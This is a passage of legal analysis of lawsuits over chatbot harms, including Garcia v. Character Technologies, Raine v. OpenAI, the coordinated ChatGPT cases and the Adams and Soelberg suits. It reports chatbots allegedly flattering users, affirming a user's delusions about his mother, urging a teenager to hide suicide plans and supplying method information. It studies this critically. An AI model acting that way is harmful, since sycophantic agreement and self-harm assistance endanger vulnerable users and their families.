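Goldman calls Conway's doubts "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong", because stringing words together is what speech means. He argues that one can question who is speaking, but not whether there is speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers express themselves when they choose training material and fine-tune a model, and that users do so when they write prompts. The digital-rights group EFF likewise argues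 that people, including judges, who think of a chatbot as a speaking robot can overlook the human choices behind its words.

FIRE also argues that people have sued AI companies for defamation over chatbots' false statements, and that only speech can defame. This is a good reason to reject the idea that chatbot output is never speech. But it also shows that speech can still lead to liability, since people can recover damages for defamation.

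The older media cases are more helpful to the companies. In 1979 a federal court in Florida rejected a claim that television networks had a duty to protect a boy who was allegedly addicted to violent programmes and copied what he saw. A Texas court refused in 1997 to make a record company police its recordings because it feared that only the blandest music would remain. A California court had expressed a similar concern about television in 1981. FIRE expects chatbots to become similarly bland if their makers are held liable whenever someone reacts badly to an idea. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, writes that treating chatbot output as protected speech would defeat most injury claims, unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

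Garcia's main reply, as the National Constitution Center recounts, was that AI output is not speech unless it reflects a person's intention to communicate something. She cited a 1983 case in which an appeals court doubted that a talking cat named Blackie had free-speech rights. Her reply does distinguish the media cases, in which people wrote the programmes and songs, because nobody at Character Technologies chose the words that Sewell read.

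However, it does not fully answer the company. FIRE notes that nobody claimed rights for the chatbot. The defence relied on the rights of users, and Conway's own order quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech", not "speakers". Garcia's complaint also described the characters' output as the defendants' words, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there was no speaker. The companies have the opposite problem, because they want the words protected without accepting responsibility for them.

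Another reply is that a plaintiff can challenge how a company designed a product without challenging the product's content. A month before Conway's ruling, a federal judge in Illinois rejected this argument in *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, in which the plaintiffs claimed that the game platform Roblox was addictive. They said the companies could have fixed the features without changing any content. The judge compared this to banning authors from ending chapters on cliffhangers, on the theory that moving a chapter heading doesn't change the book's content. Goldman criticises Conway for not discussing the case, and calls her line between app and expression "illusory" because nobody can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app does.

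Goldman exaggerates when he applies this criticism to every feature. It is much stronger for features that operate through the characters' words than for a reporting button, which works whatever the characters say. He also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. The Supreme Court weakened that argument, at least for apps that offer sexual content, in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*).

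### Is a habit of agreeing design or expression?

Conway's sorting of the allegations gives some indication of how she might have treated sycophancy:

| Allegation | How Conway classed it | Could the company fix it without changing a reply? |
|---|---|---|
| No check on users' ages | Design | Yes |
| No reporting tool | Design | Yes |
| No way to exclude indecent content | Design | No |
| Human mannerisms such as "Uhm" | Design | No |
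| Sexual conversations | Content | No |
| Remarks about suicide | Content | No |
| A habit of agreeing with the user | Not considered | No |

The characters' human mannerisms are the closest comparison to sycophancy. The mannerisms consist entirely of words, yet Conway treated them as design, apparently because they are a general way of talking that the company programmed into its characters. Sycophancy is also a general way of talking, and developers can strengthen or weaken it through training.

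A sycophantic model also has no message of its own, since it may support a policy for one user and oppose it for another. This resembles Barrett's example of an algorithm that gives people whatever it predicts they will like, and preference training comes close to deliberately building such an algorithm. A federal judge went further when refusing to block a California law on children's social media feeds, telling Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. But a chatbot composes its replies rather than selecting posts that other people wrote, as a feed does.

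There are good arguments, though, that the First Amendment protects sycophancy in chatbots. It protects a politician who tells every audience what it wants to hear as fully as one who speaks candidly. Removing a chatbot's mannerisms can leave the substance of a reply unchanged, but stopping it from agreeing with its user turns "yes" into "no", which changes the content more than moving a chapter heading does. FIRE also cites several appeals courts that protect the process of creating speech as well as the result, because a government could otherwise silence people by regulating the process. On that view, the First Amendment would protect a company's choice of reward signal as fully as a novelist's choice of plot.

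FIRE's argument depends on human choice, which weakens the companies' position. FIRE quotes *Angelilli* for the principle that the First Amendment applies when algorithms generate what their "human creators intended". But OpenAI says it did not intend its April 2025 update to flatter users, and the developers of OLMo made their model more sycophantic without noticing. A company that calls flattery an accident cannot easily defend it as self-expression, but claiming it as an expressive choice helps the plaintiff prove that the company acted deliberately. A defence based on users' right to receive speech avoids this problem, which may be another reason Character Technologies chose it.

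Goldman says that generative AI is biased towards telling people what they want to hear, and concludes that encouragement of the kind Sewell received is "currently inherent" in it. If so, a plaintiff could not point to a safer design. But the experiments with OLMo contradict his conclusion, since changing the preference data almost stopped the model from abandoning correct answers. Because this behaviour depends so much on how the model is made, it looks more like a feature of the product than an opinion.

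On balance, the general tendency to agree fits better under design in Conway's distinction, and any particular reply under content. A plaintiff would still face a First Amendment defence over those replies. The claims that intrude least on speech would be that a company released a model without testing it for sycophancy, or did not warn users that it tends to agree with them, because neither requires a court to decide what a character should have said.

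### The refused appeal and the settlement

Character Technologies asked to appeal at once. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The judge can allow an appeal if the ruling involves a controlling and debatable question of law whose answer might significantly speed up the case. FIRE thought the speech question was ideal for an immediate appeal, since a ruling for the company might end the litigation.

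Garcia's side replied that the question might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential" but would do little to advance the case, according to Mealey's *Family* (2025). Conway refused four requests to file outside briefs on the matter, which she considered unhelpful (Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025)). She also refused the appeal on 15 July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would go forward even if the company won on appeal, and that the appeals court would have to examine the factual allegations instead of a pure question of law.

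The parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle", the newspaper Dawn reported. The settlement covered suits by families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and the parties did not disclose its terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In a joint statement that Calvert quotes, Character.AI and the families' law firm praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety. Several states have brought their own suits against the company.

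Conway's order does not bind other judges, even in the same district, because it is a federal trial court decision. The Eleventh Circuit could have set a rule on the First Amendment for federal courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, but the settlement ended any chance of an appeal in this case. The Florida Supreme Court is the final authority on what counts as a product under Florida law. Other judges can still adopt Conway's reasoning if they find it persuasive, and plaintiffs have reason to cite it, including in the coordinated ChatGPT cases in California.

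OpenAI has also argued in a Florida federal court that its chatbot, ChatGPT, is not a product. It made the argument in asking the court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A victim's widow has responded that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The suits are in a different federal district from Garcia's, and the judge there is not bound to adopt Conway's distinction.

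## Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

After the Character.AI settlement, the main test of whether a chatbot's agreeableness can be a design defect moved to a state court in San Francisco. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI there in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, and by December 2026 theirs was one of 33 coordinated suits. No court has ruled on the merits of any of these suits. The families' best arguments concern missing safeguards and a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI's chief executive called too sycophantic. The families will find it harder to prove that a less agreeable model would have prevented a particular death.

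### What the Raines allege

According to the original complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and numbness, and in December he mentioned suicide. His parents allege that over the following months the chatbot gave him information about methods, urged him to keep his plans from his family and offered to help him write a note. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. He died on 11 April 2025, and his parents found the conversations when they searched his devices.

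Some of the alleged replies are plainly sycophantic. When Adam wrote that life was meaningless, ChatGPT allegedly answered that the mindset "makes sense in its own dark way". Other alleged replies are dangerous because they contain practical information about suicide, which can do harm even if the chatbot disagrees with the person asking. Eliminating sycophancy would not necessarily stop a model from giving out such information.

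The Raines sued several OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally, on seven grounds:

| Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, design defect | Whether GPT-4o was defective under either California test |
| Strict liability, failure to warn | Risks that OpenAI knew of or could have known of |
| Negligence, design | Whether OpenAI took reasonable care in designing GPT-4o |
| Negligence, failure to warn | Whether a careful company would have warned teenagers and parents |
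| Unfair competition | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices |
| Wrongful death | The family's own loss |
| Survival action | Claims that Adam could have brought had he lived |

The unfair-competition claim relies partly on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately encourage or assist a suicide. Intent is hard to attribute to a company whose software wrote the replies. The Raines also argue that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence.

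The Raines blame several features of GPT-4o: a memory that was on by default, human-like expressions of empathy, sycophancy, and remarks that invited Adam to keep talking. They also object that nothing ended the conversations automatically. In the formal claim, however, they list only three defects: conflicting instructions, the lack of an automatic ending, and features designed to maximise engagement. Sycophancy falls under the third, so the Raines could win on the lack of an automatic ending even if a jury decided that an agreeable chatbot is not defective.

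The Raines' evidence that OpenAI was optimising for engagement consists mainly of the chatbot's replies. The chatbot would express concern and then continue the discussion, and it and their son Adam eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. The Raines conclude that these replies "reflected design choices that prioritized session length over user safety". But a model can learn to prolong conversations without anyone choosing that as a goal, and OpenAI denies optimising for time spent. The company's training records would be much better evidence of what it optimised for.

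The timing of one quotation also weakens the Raines' case. They try to prove sycophancy by citing OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update that it released about two weeks after Adam died and soon withdrew. GG, the late-March update that Altman also called too sycophantic, fits the dates better and may have produced the replies Adam received in his last two weeks.

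### The launch and the rules on self-harm

The Raines allege that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to present a new model, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. They rely on press reports and on statements by people who worked at OpenAI, one of whom said that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. This is good evidence that OpenAI rushed the launch, but weaker evidence that the rush led to Adam's death, because the team that had to hurry its tests studied catastrophic risks, and OpenAI had eleven months between the launch and his death to correct the model.

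OpenAI's later tests are more relevant. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests. It scored 73.5% on tests with several exchanges, which OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. The newer tests may also have used harder prompts, so longer conversations may not explain the whole drop. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

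In October 2025 the family added allegations about OpenAI's rules for its models, which they set out in their *First Amended Complaint*:

| Date | Rule on suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but do not "change or quit the conversation" |
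| February 2025 | Take extra care and never encourage or enable self-harm; the subject leaves the list of disallowed content, and the model should still not quit the conversation |

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) dates the last of these changes to two months before Adam's death. The Raines argue that, to increase engagement, OpenAI gave up a flat refusal to discuss suicide. They read the 2022 rule too broadly, because a person who says they are in despair is not asking for content that promotes self-harm. OpenAI could also reply that cutting off someone in crisis may leave them more alone.

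The instruction never to quit the conversation is harder to defend, since it made no exception for conversations where the safeguards had already failed. Yet many of the alleged replies broke the rule against enabling self-harm. That helps OpenAI show that it did not want such replies, but it also helps the Raines show that the product did not work as intended.

The family's lawyers say the amendment changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages (Ostrovsky, 2025). In the original complaint, the family had already accused OpenAI of "conscious disregard" for safety, which is enough in principle for punitive damages. The new allegations therefore matter more as evidence than as a new legal basis for those damages.

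### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in November 2025. Metz reports in *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death* that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that people had ignored his pleas for help.

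These facts could persuade a jury, but they leave a lot unanswered. The Raines say the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, so even 100 referrals would be roughly one for every 13 mentions. A referral also does little good if the chatbot later supplies information about methods. As for Adam's history, California law does not excuse a defendant just because the injured person was unusually vulnerable, although OpenAI can still argue that the outcome would have been the same without ChatGPT.

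The company also blamed Adam's "unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to the filing as quoted by PC Gamer. Under its terms, users had to follow policies that prohibited using the product for suicide or self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT in "the very way it was programmed to act".

The misuse defence looks unlikely to defeat the strict-liability claims entirely. Under California's standard jury instructions, it succeeds only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's written rules had covered suicidal users since 2022, and its software flagged 377 of the messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm. A defence based on the terms of use is no stronger, because California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. But jurors may divide responsibility between a defendant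 and the injured person even in a strict-liability case, so the misuse argument could still reduce an award.

OpenAI has two further defences that would defeat whole claims. It invokes Section 230, and it argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. The Raines' complaint inadvertently helps the second defence by using the traditional formula that the product was defective when it "left Defendants' exclusive control". ChatGPT runs on servers that OpenAI controls, and the company can change it at any time.

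### From one suit to 33

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California. Four of the users had died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking, Joe Ceccanti and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. The other three, Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin and Hannah Madden, survived and are suing over delusions and the damage that followed. In its summary of the cases, Tech Justice Law mentions debt and harm to professional reputation as part of that damage.

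All seven suits concern GPT-4o. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released the model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative" (Fortune, 2025). The allegation makes sycophancy more central than it is in the Raines' formal list of defects. If dated warnings like these exist, they would be among the most important documents in the litigation.

The plaintiffs in these suits asked for a single judge to manage their cases and the Raines' together. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing over a killing by a ChatGPT user. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinates twelve cases as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated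 state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported thirteen after the hearing, but the written order leaves out one suit because the court had no record of proper notice.

Unlike in a class action, each family in a coordinated proceeding keeps its own case and must prove its own injury, but one judge handles the shared disputes over law and evidence. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the coordination order as a sign that harm from AI has become a matter for large-scale product litigation. The number of suits supports that view, but the order doesn't show that the claims are strong, since Murphy decided only that the cases were complex and had enough in common.

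His order also halted the cases until a coordination judge took over. In the meantime, neither side could file motions about evidence or challenge the pleadings, though they still had to discuss existing disagreements over discovery. The Financial Times had already reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines in discovery for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial, a request their lawyers called harassment. A defendant that disputes causation has a reason to look for witnesses to a person's state of mind, but the request is hard to reconcile with the "care, transparency, and respect" that OpenAI promised a month later in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025).

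The number of cases has grown steadily since then. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more. Swift expected the litigation to last years. Private plaintiffs filed five complaints in one week in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the total at 33 on 1 December, all before Judge Ethan Schulman.

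Schulman has not decided whether ChatGPT is a product, and none of the cases has gone to trial. The growing number of suits shows that many families blame ChatGPT, but not how often it contributed to a death.

### Applying the two defect tests to sycophancy

Suppose a man in despair tells ChatGPT that his family would be better off without him, and ChatGPT praises his honesty and agrees. His family sues, claiming that the model's tendency to agree with users is a design defect.

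Under the consumer-expectations test, the jury would ask whether an ordinary user would expect a safer reply. Jurors could probably answer without an expert. The family should not have to explain reward models to show that the reply was unsafe, just as the passenger thrown from her seat on a bus did not have to explain bus design. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often regarded a sycophantic chatbot as objective, which supports the claim that users do not expect sycophancy.

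OpenAI could object that the family has proved only what consumers expect about one terrible reply, not about a general tendency to sycophancy. Most people would tolerate a chatbot that overpraises their poems, and some want one. The objection has force, so the family should define the defect narrowly, as agreeing with a user who shows signs of being in danger. The Raines make a similarly narrow argument, that consumers do not expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then encourage suicide.

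The risk-benefit test suits a claim about the general tendency better. Once the family had linked the design to the death, OpenAI would have to justify it. The arguments on each factor might run as follows:

| Factor | For the family | For OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the danger | Death | None of the studies proves that agreement alone causes suicide |
| Likelihood | More than a million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent | Only some of them receive a harmful reply, and many were ill before |
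| Feasibility of a safer design | Earlier versions were less agreeable | Research methods may not work on a commercial model |
| Cost | The company has retrained the model repeatedly | Older versions were worse at maths, science and coding |
| Drawbacks | A warm model can still disagree | Some users found GPT-5 cold, and a firmer model may resist valid corrections |

Users' affection for GPT-4o should count somewhat in OpenAI's favour, but less than the company might hope. If OpenAI can let the chatbot flatter people who enjoy it without also agreeing with someone who is suicidal, the benefit to the people who enjoy flattery does not justify that agreement.

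### Would a safer model have prevented the harm?

A plaintiff could propose three kinds of alternative design. One is a successor model such as GPT-5. OpenAI said it had made significant progress over GPT-4o in reducing sycophancy and avoiding emotional reliance (Fortune, 2025). However, California courts consider whether the safer design was feasible when the company supplied the product. GPT-5 came out four months after Adam died, and OpenAI can argue that it could not have released the model sooner.

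An earlier version of GPT-4o avoids that difficulty because it already existed. A jury could weigh the danger directly against the technical gains that OpenAI kept by not reverting to a version before GG. The plaintiff would still need tests showing that the earlier version responded better to people in distress.

The remaining option is a safeguard outside the model. The Raines want OpenAI to check users' ages, provide parental controls and automatically end conversations when a user discusses methods of self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). They say OpenAI already stops conversations over copyright, but in their example ChatGPT just refuses to provide the full text of a book. This shows only that the company could have blocked particular answers.

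OpenAI's detection software flagged 23 messages with more than 90% confidence, so a cut-off at that level would have given the company many chances to step in. But the software gave the last photograph Adam sent a risk score of zero. A safeguard that automatically ended the conversation would have had to act before that photograph, and Adam could have opened a new conversation unless the safeguard applied to his whole account.

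Proof of prevention is the most difficult part. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Suppose that GPT-4o responded badly to 10% of one user's messages on the subject and the newer model to 4.8%. If each reply were independent of the others, the chance of at least one bad reply in 50 would be:

GPT-4o: 1 − 0.90^50 = 99.5%

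Updated GPT-5: 1 − 0.952^50 = 91%

The number of bad replies would fall from five to between two and three, which could matter a great deal, but a heavy user would still be very likely to receive at least one. The plaintiff must therefore show that repeated agreement caused the harm, or propose a safeguard that interrupts the whole sequence.

The transcripts allow a more direct test. An expert could give both GG and an earlier version of the model a user's real conversation up to a critical reply, then have each generate that reply a hundred times. If GG agreed with the user in 60 cases and the earlier version in 10, the family would have good evidence that the design change mattered. The test becomes less reliable after the first altered reply, because nobody knows what the user would have written next. It also requires the old versions, which only OpenAI has, so the families need the company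 to preserve them.

Later suits make it harder to present GPT-5 as the safe alternative. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, when GPT-5 models had been ChatGPT's default for months. In a suit that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October, his father alleges that the chatbot introduced dark philosophical ideas and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias mentioned suicide. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that the father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions. If his account is right, a less sycophantic model can still fail a vulnerable teenager.

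### Whether jurors may hear about later repairs

California does not let plaintiffs use a defendant's later safety improvements to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability. The manufacturer of an off-road vehicle had switched to a stronger metal for the gearbox after an accident, and the jury could hear about the change. The court doubted that a mass producer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a dangerous product unimproved just to keep such evidence out of one trial.

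Whether ChatGPT is a product therefore affects which evidence the families can use, as well as which claims they can bring. If it is a product, they can use GPT-5 and the parental controls OpenAI introduced after the suit as proof that GPT-4o was defective. If only the negligence claims survive, as in the social media trial, they could not use these changes to prove carelessness, though a judge might admit them for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if OpenAI denies it. The federal rule also excludes later changes as proof of a defect, so plaintiffs who rely on GPT-4o's successors have good reason to prefer a state court.

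### Can an opaque model have a design?

No engineer chose the words that Adam read, and nobody can trace a reply through billions of numerical settings to a particular decision. Bathaee (2018) argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that systems this opaque undermine legal tests that depend on what someone intended or could foresee. It is hard to say that developers designed a model to do something they couldn't predict.

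Choi (2019) accepts in *Crashworthy Code* that nobody can make complex software free of errors. He compares it to cars, whose makers must protect passengers in a crash even though they cannot prevent every crash. For a chatbot, that would mean limiting the damage when the model goes wrong, for example by detecting that a user is in crisis or involving a person. A court could examine those protections without having to explain why the model gave a particular reply.

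Choi's approach fits the missing safeguards, and sycophancy is also less opaque than Bathaee's argument implies. OpenAI chose to reward thumbs-up clicks, and Blank and colleagues changed how often a model gave way by swapping labels in its training data. A developer may be unable to predict a particular sentence but still able to control the tendency behind it. Similarly, a drug maker cannot say which patients will have a reaction but can measure how many do.

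Identifying which design the plaintiff used is harder. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and each could have changed how much it agreed with users. Someone who talked to it from September to April may have used several versions, trained with different rewards and with different faults. Each family will need records showing which version was in use on each date.

### Suicide as an intervening act

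Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the chain of causation between a wrongdoer's conduct and the death. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court decision, a negligent defendant is liable for a suicide if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable suicidal impulse, but not if the person understood the act and could have resisted. A defendant who intended to cause serious mental distress can be liable without proof of such an impulse.

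This could be OpenAI's best defence in the cases that involve a death. Many of the alleged conversations include weeks of planning, which a defence expert might present as evidence of control. The families' experts can reply that planning is common in severe depression and does not show that a person, least of all a child, was free to stop. The Raines' amended complaint shifts to alleging intentional misconduct, but this may help them less than it first appears, because they allege that OpenAI intended to keep Adam engaged, not to distress him.

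Long (2019) argues in *Abolishing the Suicide Rule* that courts should stop treating suicide as a special case and apply the ordinary rules of causation. His proposal suits these cases well. If a product is dangerous because it may encourage suicidal users, it makes little sense to treat a user's suicide as an unrelated event.

The opposing view is that people who try to help should not become responsible whenever they fail. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that a church's counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist, partly because such a duty could deter people from seeking help. OpenAI could similarly argue that if every conversation about suicide risked liability, it might have its chatbot refuse the subject and turn away the people it now helps.

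*Nally* protects a helper who does too little, so it is a good precedent against a claim that ChatGPT should have called the police. It is a poor defence to a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the user or supplied information about methods, and the families therefore have a stronger answer to *Nally* when they attack what the chatbot contributed. Those same claims are more vulnerable to a free speech defence, because they concern the chatbot's words rather than missing safeguards.

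Brooks, Irwin and Madden avoid the problem because they are alive. They can also testify about what they were thinking, so they do not have to prove it from transcripts alone. Their difficulty is the kind of injury they claim, because courts have long been more reluctant to compensate psychological harm and lost money than a death.

### Section 230 and text that a model composes

Section 230 covers only information that comes from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. OpenAI therefore loses this protection if it is partly responsible for creating ChatGPT's replies.

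Miers (2023) argues in *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* that these tools deserve protection because their output, like a search engine's suggestions, depends on what a user types and on text that other people wrote. She also fears that without immunity only the largest companies could afford to offer them. Perault (2023) expects courts to find that existing law does not provide this immunity because a language model helps to develop its output. In *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, he too worries about how the resulting lawsuits would affect smaller firms.

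Perault has the better reading. A prompt may explain why the chatbot discussed a subject, but the user did not write the reply. Training on other people's writing does not make the reply their information, just as a novelist who has read other people's books is still the author of the novel. Miers's argument is stronger where ChatGPT quotes a web page word for word. Sycophancy is very different from quotation, because the model adds the agreement to what the user wrote.

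The defence could matter more for claims about replies that mix sources, such as a reply that repeats a dangerous passage from a website and then praises the user for asking. A court might consider the passage and the praise separately. It would not need to do this for a claim that OpenAI failed to warn users about its own model.

### Where evidence of intent matters

The families do not need evidence of intent to establish strict liability for a design defect, but their warning claims depend on what OpenAI knew or could have known about the specific risk. Federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a related suit over a killing, reasoning that a company might know about a danger of self-harm without knowing about a danger to others, the Daily Journal reports.

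Punitive damages require the strongest evidence. In California, a family can recover them through the survival action but not for its own loss in the wrongful-death claim. The Raines would have to prove that a director, officer or managing agent of OpenAI consciously disregarded the danger to users like Adam, or approved of others doing so. The hurried launch and the changed rules on self-harm support an inference of conscious disregard, but each has an innocent explanation. Messages in which safety staff warned the company's leaders about suicidal users would be far more persuasive.

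Some of the later cases may be stronger on this point. OpenAI publicly connected sycophancy with risks to mental health and emotional over-reliance on 2 May 2025, three weeks after Adam died. Zane Shamblin died that July, while GPT-4o was still the default model. His parents can therefore ask who decided to keep running a version descended from GG after OpenAI had acknowledged the danger, and why.

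## Lawsuits over people harmed by a chatbot's user

Some of the suits against OpenAI concern people who never used ChatGPT but were killed by someone who did. OpenAI cannot hold these victims to terms of use they never accepted, or blame them for misusing the product. But their families' claims depend on whether the company owed a duty to outsiders, whether it could have foreseen the danger to them, and whether the user's crime relieves it of responsibility. Sycophancy matters most to such a claim when a chatbot has confirmed a delusion about a particular person, as ChatGPT allegedly did before a killing in Greenwich, Connecticut.

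### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams. Police say he beat and strangled her in August 2025 and then killed himself. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* dates the deaths to 3 August. Other reports give 5 August, possibly because police found the bodies that day.

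Soelberg posted several hours of video in which he scrolls through his conversations with the chatbot, so part of the evidence is public. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the chatbot tells him he is not mentally ill, affirms his suspicion that people are conspiring against him, and says he has a divine purpose.

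Adams's estate alleges that when Soelberg said Adams and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents, ChatGPT treated this as part of a coordinated assassination attempt. The estate also alleges that when the printer in her home office blinked, ChatGPT told him that it was a surveillance device and that she knew about it.

The reply about the poisoning is sycophantic, since it affirms a belief that Soelberg already held. The reply about the printer may be worse, because ChatGPT may have supplied part of the delusion. If the full logs show that he was only uneasy about a blinking light and that ChatGPT was the one to connect it to his mother, it would be harder for OpenAI to argue that he would have come to see her as an enemy anyway.

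The public conversations contain no specific discussion of killing her or himself. Her estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the complete chat history. The company called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but did not respond to the substance of the allegations.

### The suits by the two estates

Both estates are suing OpenAI, and both make claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death. They are suing over different deaths:

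| | Adams's estate | Soelberg's estate |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | First County Bank, her executor | Emily Lyons, administrator of his estate |
| Filed | 11 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |
| Court | California state court, among the coordinated ChatGPT cases | Federal court in San Francisco |
| Death at issue | Her killing | His suicide |
| Use of ChatGPT | None | Hundreds of hours with GPT-4o |
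| Likely defence | Her son's crime caused her death | His suicide was his own act, and he had accepted the terms of use |

Adams's estate is also suing Microsoft, alleging that the company approved GPT-4o's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut short the safety tests. Collins and colleagues describe the estate's suit as the first to link a chatbot to a homicide.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less sycophantic GPT-5 on 7 August, four days after the deaths. Adams's estate may be able to use that change to help prove a design defect, but Soelberg's estate may not, because state and federal courts have different rules on using later improvements as evidence.

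### The April 2026 order in Lyons v. OpenAI

In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate, or to pause it until the state case was over. The company argued that two suits over the same events would waste resources and produce piecemeal litigation, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). OpenAI relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court defer to a similar state case in exceptional circumstances.

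In a five-page order on 13 April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal case, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve it. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports his reasoning that GPT-4o might have encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death but not Soelberg's suicide, or the reverse. He also criticised OpenAI for repeatedly misstating the law. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the company had suggested that federal courts must defer to parallel state cases, when the doctrine only allows them to.

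The order settles only where the estate can pursue its claims. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it is defective, whether it contributed to either death, or whether the estate's allegations, if true, would support a legal claim. Public reports up to early December 2026 mention no later ruling in the case.

### What a company owes to bystanders

Product-liability law has protected bystanders for decades. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), a car with an alleged defect swerved into oncoming traffic, and the Supreme Court of California let the people in the other car sue the manufacturer under strict liability. The court thought bystanders deserved, if anything, more protection than buyers, because bystanders have no chance to inspect a product or choose a more reputable brand. Adams's estate similarly says that she could not protect herself from a danger she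 could not see.

For the same reason, the design claim is probably stronger than the failure-to-warn claim. A warning that ChatGPT tends to agree with its users would have appeared on Soelberg's screen, and he was unlikely to trust it over a chatbot that told him he was sane. Adams would have had to hear about the risk some other way and recognise it in her son.

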